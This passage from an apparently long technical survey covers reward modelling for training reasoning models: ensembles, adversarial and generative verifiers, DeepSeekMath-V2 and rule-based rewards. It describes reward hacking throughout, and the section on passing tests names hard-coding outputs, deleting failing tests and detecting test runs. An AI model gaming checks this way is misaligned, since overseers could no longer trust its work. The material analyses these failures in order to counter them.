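Coste and colleagues tested the formulas in a copy of Gao and colleagues' experiment, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. Most of their ensembles had five members with 44 million parameters each. The members learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the final scoring layer. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also flipped 25% of the preference labels at random in some runs.

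In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples, taking the minimum score across an ensemble of reward models, or penalising disagreement between them, showed no over-optimisation. Taking the plain mean did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

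In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalty reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a strength of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong to prevent over-optimisation, and its policy ended with a much lower gold score. The ensemble therefore let the policy learn more before over-optimisation began.

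The main drawback is that five models must be held in memory and must each score every answer. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reduced these demands by giving one shared network three small scoring layers and taking the lowest of their scores. With 1.3-billion-parameter models, this reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to reduce these demands, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models to make one. It also cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate low-rank adapters (small trainable additions to a shared network) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with only separate scoring layers.

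### Errors that every member shares

How much an ensemble helps depends on how similar its members' errors are. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average score then has a variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

In the earlier example with normally distributed values and errors, half of a selected answer's score was true value and half was error. Averaging five members with independent errors would raise the true share to 83%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five members raise it to 63%, and no number of members can raise it above 67%. With a correlation of 0.9, five members raise it only to 52%.

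Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined where such similarity comes from. The Google researchers pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each size and task.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They disagreed much more on answers outside that data. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they made different choices more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run were more likely to overrate the same answers.

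Adding a constant to all of a question's scores doesn't change the usual Bradley-Terry loss, so the lowest score in an ensemble could simply come from the member with the lowest constant. To make the members' scores comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

One study compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run. In best-of-n selection, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's summary 90.0% of the time with an ensemble from different runs, 87.3% with an ensemble from the same run and 85.3% with a single reward model. A larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, judged the summaries. In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and rarest with ensembles from different runs,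 where it appeared only with the smallest models.

A separate language-model judge that had not been trained on the preference data showed more over-optimisation than this. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are therefore less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, who built all the reward models in their ensemble from one pretrained model. One reason may be that Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, while Coste and colleagues used a gold model's labels with random noise. Random noise doesn't favour any particular style, so the reward models are less likely to learn the same bias from it.

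Even the members of the diverse ensembles shared biases. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Training on summary preferences doubled both the length of the summaries and the length of the longest sequence they shared with the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

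Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad. They suggest that ensembles do this less well for answers far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. Mathematics is likely to have a similar problem when the members learn from the same kind of label. For example, five process reward models trained on completion-based labels would probably all accept line 5 of solution B, even if their random seeds differed.

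### Training a reward model against an adversary

Another approach gives the reward model more difficult examples to learn from. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained two models against each other. A generator takes a correct step from a reference solution and tries to change it into a plausible false one. A process reward model then accepts or rejects the result. Both learn by reinforcement learning:

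| Generated step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Accepts | +1 | −1 |
| False | Rejects | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Accepts | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Rejects | −1 | −1 |

A fixed program determines whether the generated step is false by comparing it with the reference step. It first requires the two to be similar in length and wording, so the generator can't succeed with an irrelevant step. It then checks whether they are algebraically equivalent, give the same numbers and use the same variables consistently. The method needs reference solutions, but no human labels for individual steps.

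One problem shows how the generator's errors changed during training. Someone rolls a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the result is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of a 2 on the next roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it misread the rule. Near the end, it correctly found a probability of 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even roll, but took their simple average to get 1/4. The correct answer is 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

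The generator and the reward model both started from Llama-3.1-8B and were trained alternately. Half of the reward model's training examples were reference steps. The rest came from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model would still detect older kinds of error.

Juneja and colleagues first used the reward model to guide four language models as they solved problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing process reward model, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions, but their detailed results imply gains of about 2.3 and 3.1 points. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower on MATH-500, which resembles the training data, but 5.2 points higher on OlympiadBench. This pattern is still encouraging, because it is what one would expect if the reward model had learned something from the generator's errors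 that transfers to new problems.

They also used the finished reward model to train a policy, Gemma-3-12B, with GRPO on the MATH dataset. The competing process reward model in the table was trained on labels from tree search.

| Reward used in training | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| Answer matching | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| Competing process reward model | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
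| Adversarially trained reward model | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

The adversarially trained model scored highest on all three benchmarks, and its lead over answer matching was largest on JEEBench. The table omits two other competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC, because the published scores are much higher on the harder one, which suggests that someone swapped the labels. The untrained policy's scores are also identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a vote over five samples, so comparisons between the three rewards are safer than comparisons with the untrained policy.

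Adversarial training took modestly more compute than training the competing reward model, at 72 GPU-hours compared with 60. Scoring an answer takes the same amount of compute with either model.

The reward model still tended to miss theorems applied where their conditions don't hold. In one solution, it accepted a test for alternating series used on a series whose terms don't alternate one by one. Juneja and colleagues think the generator rarely managed to produce such errors, which may reflect the limited ability of an 8-billion-parameter model. They found that a larger generator improved results more than a larger reward model did.

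A more basic limit is that the generator is rewarded only for false steps that the reward model accepts. The policies in the section on process reward models hacked their rewards with steps that were useless but not false, such as "Thank you", empty plans and repetition. This generator would lose a point for writing such a step, so the reward model never has to learn that a step can be useless without being false. To cover that case, the generator would have to be rewarded for anything that earns a high score without helping to solve the problem, which is much harder for a fixed program to check.

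### Reasoning before judging

A reward model that outputs only a number has to judge a solution in a single pass. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained generative reward models to write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. The model first classifies the task as a reasoning problem or ordinary chat. For a reasoning problem, it works out its own solution and compares both answers with it. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric and uses it to evaluate the answers.

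Training had two stages for models that began without strong reasoning skills. The models first learned to imitate about 8,700 written judgements from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after OpenAI's o3 rewrote the quarter or so that had picked the wrong answer. They then trained with GRPO on 64,000 preference pairs, with a reward of +1 for choosing the preferred answer and −1 otherwise.

While preparing the data, Chen and colleagues found an example of the kind of shortcut described earlier. In about 30% of a widely used preference dataset, mostly mathematics and code, the rejected answers consistently contained a chat-formatting marker and the accepted ones did not. A reward model could have ranked those pairs perfectly from the marker alone. Chen and colleagues removed that part of the data, a simple fix that didn't depend on the rest of their method.

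RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small differences in content despite differences in style. The best 32-billion-parameter version chose correctly 91.8% of the time in mathematics and 74.1% in code, while the best results among the other models tested were 73.9% and 63.7%. On RewardBench, an older and easier test, the same version scored 90.9%, but a larger model that outputs only a score got 95.1%.

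To test whether reasoning caused the improvement, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data to give its verdict without reasoning first. It averaged 77.4% on three benchmarks, while the reasoning version averaged 81.2%. For judging mathematics, the starting model's mathematical ability seems to matter even more. Of two 7-billion-parameter versions, the one based on a reasoning model scored 83.9% on RM-Bench mathematics, compared with 67.0% for the one based on an ordinary instruction-following model.

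The judgements take much more computation, since the model may write up to 8,192 tokens for each one. Comparing answers in pairs adds to the computation, because a GRPO group of eight answers contains 28 pairs. A trainer could make fewer comparisons by comparing each answer with a single reference, or reduce the delay by judging one batch while the policy writes the next, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

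*RM-R1* tests its reward model's judgements on fixed answers and does not train a policy against it, so the reward model's high accuracy is weak evidence that it would resist exploitation. Training runs with other generative reward models have had mixed results. *ScalePRM*'s written explanations improved the policy, but in experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the policies learned to produce outputs that misled even the gold judge.

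### Checking the reasons for a verdict

A written judgement can also contain the right verdict but invented reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a system that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Proofs are hard for a learned reward model to judge because they often have no final answer to match.

The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof and had a language model write candidate proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The team trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score, with the reward

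$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|)$$

where $s$ is the mathematician's score, $s'$ is the verifier's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward checks only the score. If a proof deserves 0 because of a mistake in its third line, a verifier that gives it 0 for an imaginary mistake in its tenth line gets full marks. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the team used those grades to train a meta-verifier. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The team then trained the verifier again, with the meta-verifier's grade multiplied into its reward:

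$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The verifier now gets little or no reward for a correct score with invented reasons. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that measured this increase had also supplied the reward, so some of the increase could be over-optimisation.

### Training a prover to assess its own work

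The next stage uses the verifier as a reward model for a proof generator. Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to check its own proof tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore required each response to include a proof and an assessment of it, and rewarded both:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}\big)$$

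Here $R_Y$ and $s$ both denote the verifier's score for the proof, and $s'$ is the score the generator gives its own proof. $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the grade for the generator's written assessment. The table gives the reward for several cases, assuming that $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 1 whenever $s' = s$.

| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
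| Flawed | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

When the verifier is right, the generator gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and the highest reward for fixing it. When the verifier misses the flaw, a generator that points it out loses 0.24. The reward therefore encourages the generator to agree with the verifier, which promotes honesty only where the verifier is accurate.

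As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the verifier needs new training data. Marking long proofs by hand is slow, and the team eventually automated it:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a new proof.
2. The meta-verification step checks each analysis that reports a fault several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
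4. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1.
5. In unclear cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to a mathematician.

A calculation shows why both kinds of check are necessary. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. But if each analysis also has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a flaw in a sound proof, 96% of sound proofs would get at least one false complaint. The meta-verification step is meant to remove those complaints, and Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

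Each round trains the verifier, then starts the generator from the verifier's parameters and trains it to write proofs. The next round's verifier starts from a model that combines both skills. In the last two rounds, automatic labels completely replaced human ones. The paper says the automatic labels agreed well with mathematicians' judgements but gives no agreement rate.

### What the competition results show

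For the hardest problems, the final model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round, it kept the 64 best proofs and paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that had found faults. It wrote a revised proof for each pair, and stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
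|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level, and the model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. The results are also good evidence that the verifier was reliable. The mathematicians judged the selected proof fully correct on 20 of the 24 problems, even though a search through thousands of proofs could have favoured ones the verifier overrated. On most of the other four, the model had identified real faults in its own proof, so the verifier did not seem to be passing bad proofs.

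DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but this result is less independent because the scores came from the same verifier that had trained it, which could favour the style of proof it had rewarded. The competition results come from the finished system, so they don't show how much meta-verification contributed. The competition problems had also been public for months before the paper appeared, and the model's training data may have included some of them.

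The search took a lot of compute. If every revised proof also received 64 analyses, one problem could require more than 8,000 proofs and half a million analyses. Repeated checking also has the same weakness as an ensemble whose members share a bias. If the verifier has a 1% chance of detecting a flaw, 64 checks have only a 47% chance of finding it, and if the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, more checks don't help. The generator starts from the verifier's own parameters, so it may well miss the same flaws. The mathematicians could have caught such errors in the 24 competition proofs, but the model alone produced the labels in the last two rounds of training.

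## Rewards computed by rules, tests and proof checkers

A developer can avoid a learned verifier's blind spots by computing rewards with a program that compares two numbers, runs some code or checks a formal proof. Such a program has no training data to pick up a bias from, and a confident opening sentence in a response doesn't change its result. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from early 2025, is the best-known reasoning model trained with rewards of this kind.

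### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. Developers usually train a base model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the policy tried. Training ran for 10,400 steps. In each step, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the 16 answers to each question with one another.

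The reward has two terms with equal weight, according to *DeepSeek-R1*:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

In mathematics, the policy must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. In programming, a compiler runs the policy's code on test cases. The format term rewards the policy for enclosing its reasoning between two markers, separate from the final answer. Neither the correctness checks nor the format term depends on what the reasoning contains.

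If the format and accuracy terms are each worth 1 point, a wrong answer in the right layout gets the same reward as a right answer in the wrong layout. The layout is easy to learn, though, and once every answer in a group has it, the format term adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out of the advantage, which then depends only on accuracy.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using a learned reward model here, whether to score outcomes or steps. It had seen policies hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the models takes a lot of computing power and complicates training. Retraining looked like a promising remedy in Gao and colleagues' formula, but a program that matches answers never needs it.

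During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 answers reached 86.7%. The answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although the reward wasn't based on length or word choice.

### How much of the rise is due to the reward

A rule-based reward was clearly enough to produce a strong mathematical model. DeepSeek's main result doesn't show whether a learned reward would have done worse, because it includes no run that used a learned reward with the same model, questions and number of steps. The paper's one example of reward hacking comes from the helpfulness reward model, which was never meant to judge mathematics. Smaller controlled comparisons have had mixed results. All four of Cai and colleagues' policies did better with a rule-based checker than with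 a language-model judge, but *ScalePRM*'s reward model beat answer matching on all six benchmarks.

The rise also had other causes. Accuracy jumped after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Some models gain accuracy even from random rewards, which the next section covers, so an improvement during training is by itself weak evidence about the reward.

The starting model mattered too. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, notes that the policy learns nothing from a question if all its answers are wrong. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of producing at least one right answer in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is about one in 600. DeepSeek-V3-Base already guessed well because it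 had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Memorization could also have helped, though it is unlikely to be the main explanation. The base model's training data runs to July 2024, some months after AIME 2024 took place. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words with a test question, but this doesn't catch paraphrases. However, the later model DeepSeek-R1 solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which came out after its training, compared with 79.8% on AIME 2024.

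### What each check guarantees

Answer matching is one of three common kinds of automatic check.

| Check | What a pass guarantees | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer equals the stored one | The reasoning, or the stored answer |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on every other input |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions | Whether the formal statement matches the original question |

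Answer matching is least reliable when answers are easy to guess. DeepSeek's training data for its reasoning models includes 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a random guess earns the full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time.

Unit tests are small automatic checks that run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one. If a faulty program gives wrong output on a share $e$ of all inputs, the chance that it passes $n$ randomly chosen tests is

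$$(1-e)^n$$

Choosing tests well matters more than having many of them. For example, a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is wrong for three years in every 400, such as 1900 and 2100. It would pass 100 tests on random years 47% of the time, but a single test on the year 1900 would catch the error.

For several thousand competition problems without public tests, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then kept the sets of tests that caught known incorrect solutions. The procedure is sensible, but it selects tests that catch the mistakes people make, and a policy may learn to make different ones.

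A formal proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee. Lean, the one most used in AI research, is a programming language in which a mathematical statement and its proof are both code. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps in the proof. Although solution B to the fraction problem ends with 14, the kernel would reject it at line 4, because 5x = 6x + 14 doesn't follow from 5x = 2(3x − 7).

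The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, dividing one natural number by another rounds down. If someone wrote the fraction problem with natural numbers, 2/5 would become 0, and Lean would accept a proof that 15 is a solution, since 15/38 also rounds down to 0. A trainer also has to reject proofs that contain Lean's placeholder for a missing step or add their own axioms, because either would let a policy "prove" anything.

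AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, using Lean to check whether each proof was valid. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Lean could not check whether those translations matched the original problems.

DeepSeek left proofs out of the mathematics data for its R1 models because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. The proof checker Lean would have solved that problem only for questions that someone had already translated into its formal language, and only if the policy could write its proofs in that language. A proof checker cannot reward a proof written in ordinary prose, even a good one.

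### Right answers in the wrong form

Answer matching often fails by rejecting a right answer because of how the policy wrote it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *TinyV* using Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 problems with reference answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each problem four times and checked the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used program that can recognise some equivalent expressions. Two language models then re-examined the 226,000 answers the program had marked wrong, and the researchers counted an answer as a false negative if both models judged it right.

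By this count, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were right. When the researchers checked 200 of them by hand, they disagreed with the models about only one. The paper's abstract is loosely worded, as though 38% of all answers had been wrongly rejected. The share of right answers that the program rejected must be much lower. If nearly all of the million or so answers were in the required format, that share is about 10%, consistent with the 86% average recall that Huang and colleagues reported for such programs.

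The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in either the answer or the reference. The next most common were formatting, such as missing spaces, and notation, such as writing an interval where the reference has an inequality. The error rate varied by source. In a set of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected answers were right.

The equation from *Rate or Fate?* implies that random false negatives only slow learning, but they do the most harm when right answers are rare. If a policy solves a hard problem once in eight attempts and the program rejects that one answer, every advantage in the group is zero. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, the program found no right answer for half of the questions, while the language models found none for only 35%. The policy therefore learned nothing from about 15% of the questions even though it had solved them.

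Their remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that rechecks only the answers the program rejects, much like Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier. It increased the resources needed for training by 6%. The table gives accuracy after GRPO training on 5,000 questions.

| Policy and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, program only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
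| Qwen2.5-7B, program and TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, program only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, program and TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the researchers built from 250 questions whose answers are hard to check. On the other three, the general model's average rose by only 0.2 points and the mathematical model's by 1.6. These figures may slightly understate TinyV's benefit, because Prime Verifier scored those three benchmarks and would have rejected some right answers there too. But the researchers chose training questions known to produce false negatives, so TinyV would probably help less with a typical set of questions.

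TinyV is itself a learned verifier, in the same arrangement that Huang and colleagues' policy exploited by answering with a single bracket.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

The opposite error is to reward a solution that has the right answer but faulty reasoning. Kambhampati's main objection to the claims about R1-Zero is that its reward reinforces every token in a solution that reaches the right answer, including tokens in dead ends. He thinks it strange to train a model on outcomes alone and then conclude that it has learned something about the process.

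Even when only the answer is checked, sound reasoning still earns more reward on average if it reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* makes a similar argument. It also introduces a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a success only if both the steps and the answer are right. It reports that, by this measure, training on checkable answers extends what models can solve.

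The formula for a noisy verifier makes the condition exact. Treat answer matching as an imperfect test of whether the reasoning is sound. Its false positive rate is the probability $u$ that unsound reasoning ends in the right answer, and its false negative rate is $1-s$, where $s$ is the probability that sound reasoning does. The gap is then

$$1 - a - b = 1 - u - (1-s) = s - u$$

If sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time, the gap is large, at 0.7. But if the policy can get the answer some other way, such as by remembering it, unsound reasoning might succeed as often as sound reasoning. The reward would then no longer favour sound reasoning.

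In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 9,000 problems with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators then examined the model's solutions to problems from four benchmarks and sorted the flawed solutions with right answers into six kinds.

| Flaw | Example | Count |
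|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing three cases and declaring a rule | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing x = 1003 after some confused algebra | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

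Some of these flaws are much more serious than others. Many careful people divide by x without stating that x is nonzero. A miracle step is worse because the solution jumps to the correct value with no derivation.

To find out where those values came from, the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems where the model had used a miracle step and 63% of problems with the other flaws. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time.

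Mang and colleagues think the model memorised many of these answers before the reinforcement learning began, but they call the evidence correlational. A model may also be able to estimate an answer from the problem without having seen it. Their lists of guesses cover a different range of numbers for each problem, which fits that explanation fairly well too.

Larger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning, though less often. The researchers selected 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose questions prone to this failure, so the rates on ordinary questions should be lower.

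The proposed fix is a learned reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, aimed at the six flaws, and used it to score sample solutions from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict those scores and used its predictions as the reward in place of answer matching. They counted how many AIME 2024 problems each policy solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

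| Reward used in training | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric reward model | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Across the evaluation, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions leaving more room for small mistakes.

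The improvement is large, but Gemini wrote the rubrics, provided the scores and judged whether the final solutions were sound. In human checks, its judgements were fairly accurate, with an F1 score of 0.90, and didn't favour the rubric-trained policy. Still, 1,024 attempts give it many chances to make a mistake. If it passes 1% of flawed solutions and a problem has 100 flawed solutions with the right answer, it will pass at least one of them 63% of the time. The figures in the last column are therefore probably too high for both policies.

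The experiment also compares two trained policies, so it can't show whether answer matching made flawed reasoning more common than before training or merely failed to remove it. And any improvement may come more from the teacher than from the rubrics. The researchers say they could not afford to test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics.

In the researchers' tests, one off-the-shelf process reward model detected flawed solutions with an F1 score of 0.38, compared with 0.69 for the rubric model. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because developers often train process reward models on solutions filtered by their final answer, which gives the models the same bias toward right final answers that they are supposed to correct. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions to which the rubric model gave full marks were flawed.

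### Passing tests without doing the task

Mang and colleagues note that the programming equivalent of a miracle step is code that contains the expected outputs. If the tests for the leap-year program cover 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, a policy that can see the tests could write a table of those four years and their answers, which would pass every test but be useless for any other year.

Unlike mistakenly treating every fourth year as a leap year, hard-coding the expected outputs is something a policy can do on any task with visible tests. A table of those outputs passes every time, so by the inequality from the section on judges, it earns a higher average reward than trying to solve the task does for any policy that sometimes fails.

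Hiding the tests makes this trick almost worthless, and DeepSeek hid them for its competition problems. Tests are harder to hide in realistic software work, where they are part of the project. DeepSeek's data also includes about 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, each with faulty code and unit tests that the code partly or completely fails. A policy that can edit files in such a project could change or delete a failing test. The trainer can prevent this by running a clean copy of the tests afterwards, but the policy could still write code that recognises when a test is running.

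When a trained model games a test, an obvious possible cause is that it was trained on rewards that could be gamed. But it might also be copying shortcuts from its earlier training data or misreading what the task allows. Telling these causes apart would require training copies of the same model with and without gameable tests.

### Tasks that no rule can score

No program can reliably score an essay, a piece of advice or a summary. DeepSeek acknowledges that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and it trained R1 on those tasks with supervised examples and, briefly, with learned rewards. Rule-based training would matter much more if the skills it teaches transferred to such tasks.

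Transfer can be incomplete even within mathematics. Xu and colleagues also trained their policies on 5,000 DeepScaleR questions, whose answers are easy to check. With the same program providing the reward, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after this training, compared with 58.6% after training on the harder-to-check Big-Math questions. The difference for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was about 7 points. However, half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math, so some of the advantage may reflect familiarity with that collection rather than how checkable the questions are.

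For tasks further from mathematics, the most useful evidence comes from DeepSeek's tests of its models at each stage of training. R1-Zero was trained only with rule-based rewards. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and saved several intermediate versions. Dev1 learned from a few thousand worked examples. Dev2 added reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with rule-based rewards. Dev3 added further supervised training on both reasoning and general tasks, and the final stage added learned rewards for general questions.

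| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult general requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

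The step from Dev1 to Dev2 comes closest to isolating the effect of rule-based training. It raised the AIME score by 15 points and the programming score by 6. Scores on the three general benchmarks changed by +0.3, +5.7 and −3.8. DeepSeek concludes that this stage had little effect on benchmarks based on user preferences.

Training on checkable tasks alone can make a model worse at other things. The base model scored 58.6 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, and R1-Zero scored 12 points lower. But the score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 20.1 to 30.3. DeepSeek didn't design these comparisons to test transfer, and R1-Zero's tendency to mix English and Chinese may have lowered some of its scores without any loss of underlying ability.

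The large gains on general requests came in the final stage, when DeepSeek added the learned reward models it had avoided using for reasoning. Scores rose by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard, while mathematics and programming barely changed. A language model judges both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and DeepSeek had labelled its preference data using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that such a judge scores highly. People also seem to have liked R1, which in January 2025 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. But they were voting on the finished model, which had also been trained on about 200,000 supervised examples unrelated to reasoning, so the reward models may not explain all of its popularity.

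## Rewards taken from the model's own answers or from a reference answer

Answer matching needs a reference answer and a program that can recognise that answer in whatever form the policy writes it. Some methods drop the reference answer and compute the reward from the policy's own outputs, based on measures such as how often its attempts agree or how confident it is. Others keep the reference answer but replace the program with the probability the policy gives to that answer. Neither kind needs a separately trained reward model, but both use the policy to help grade its own answers.

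### Rewarding the majority answer

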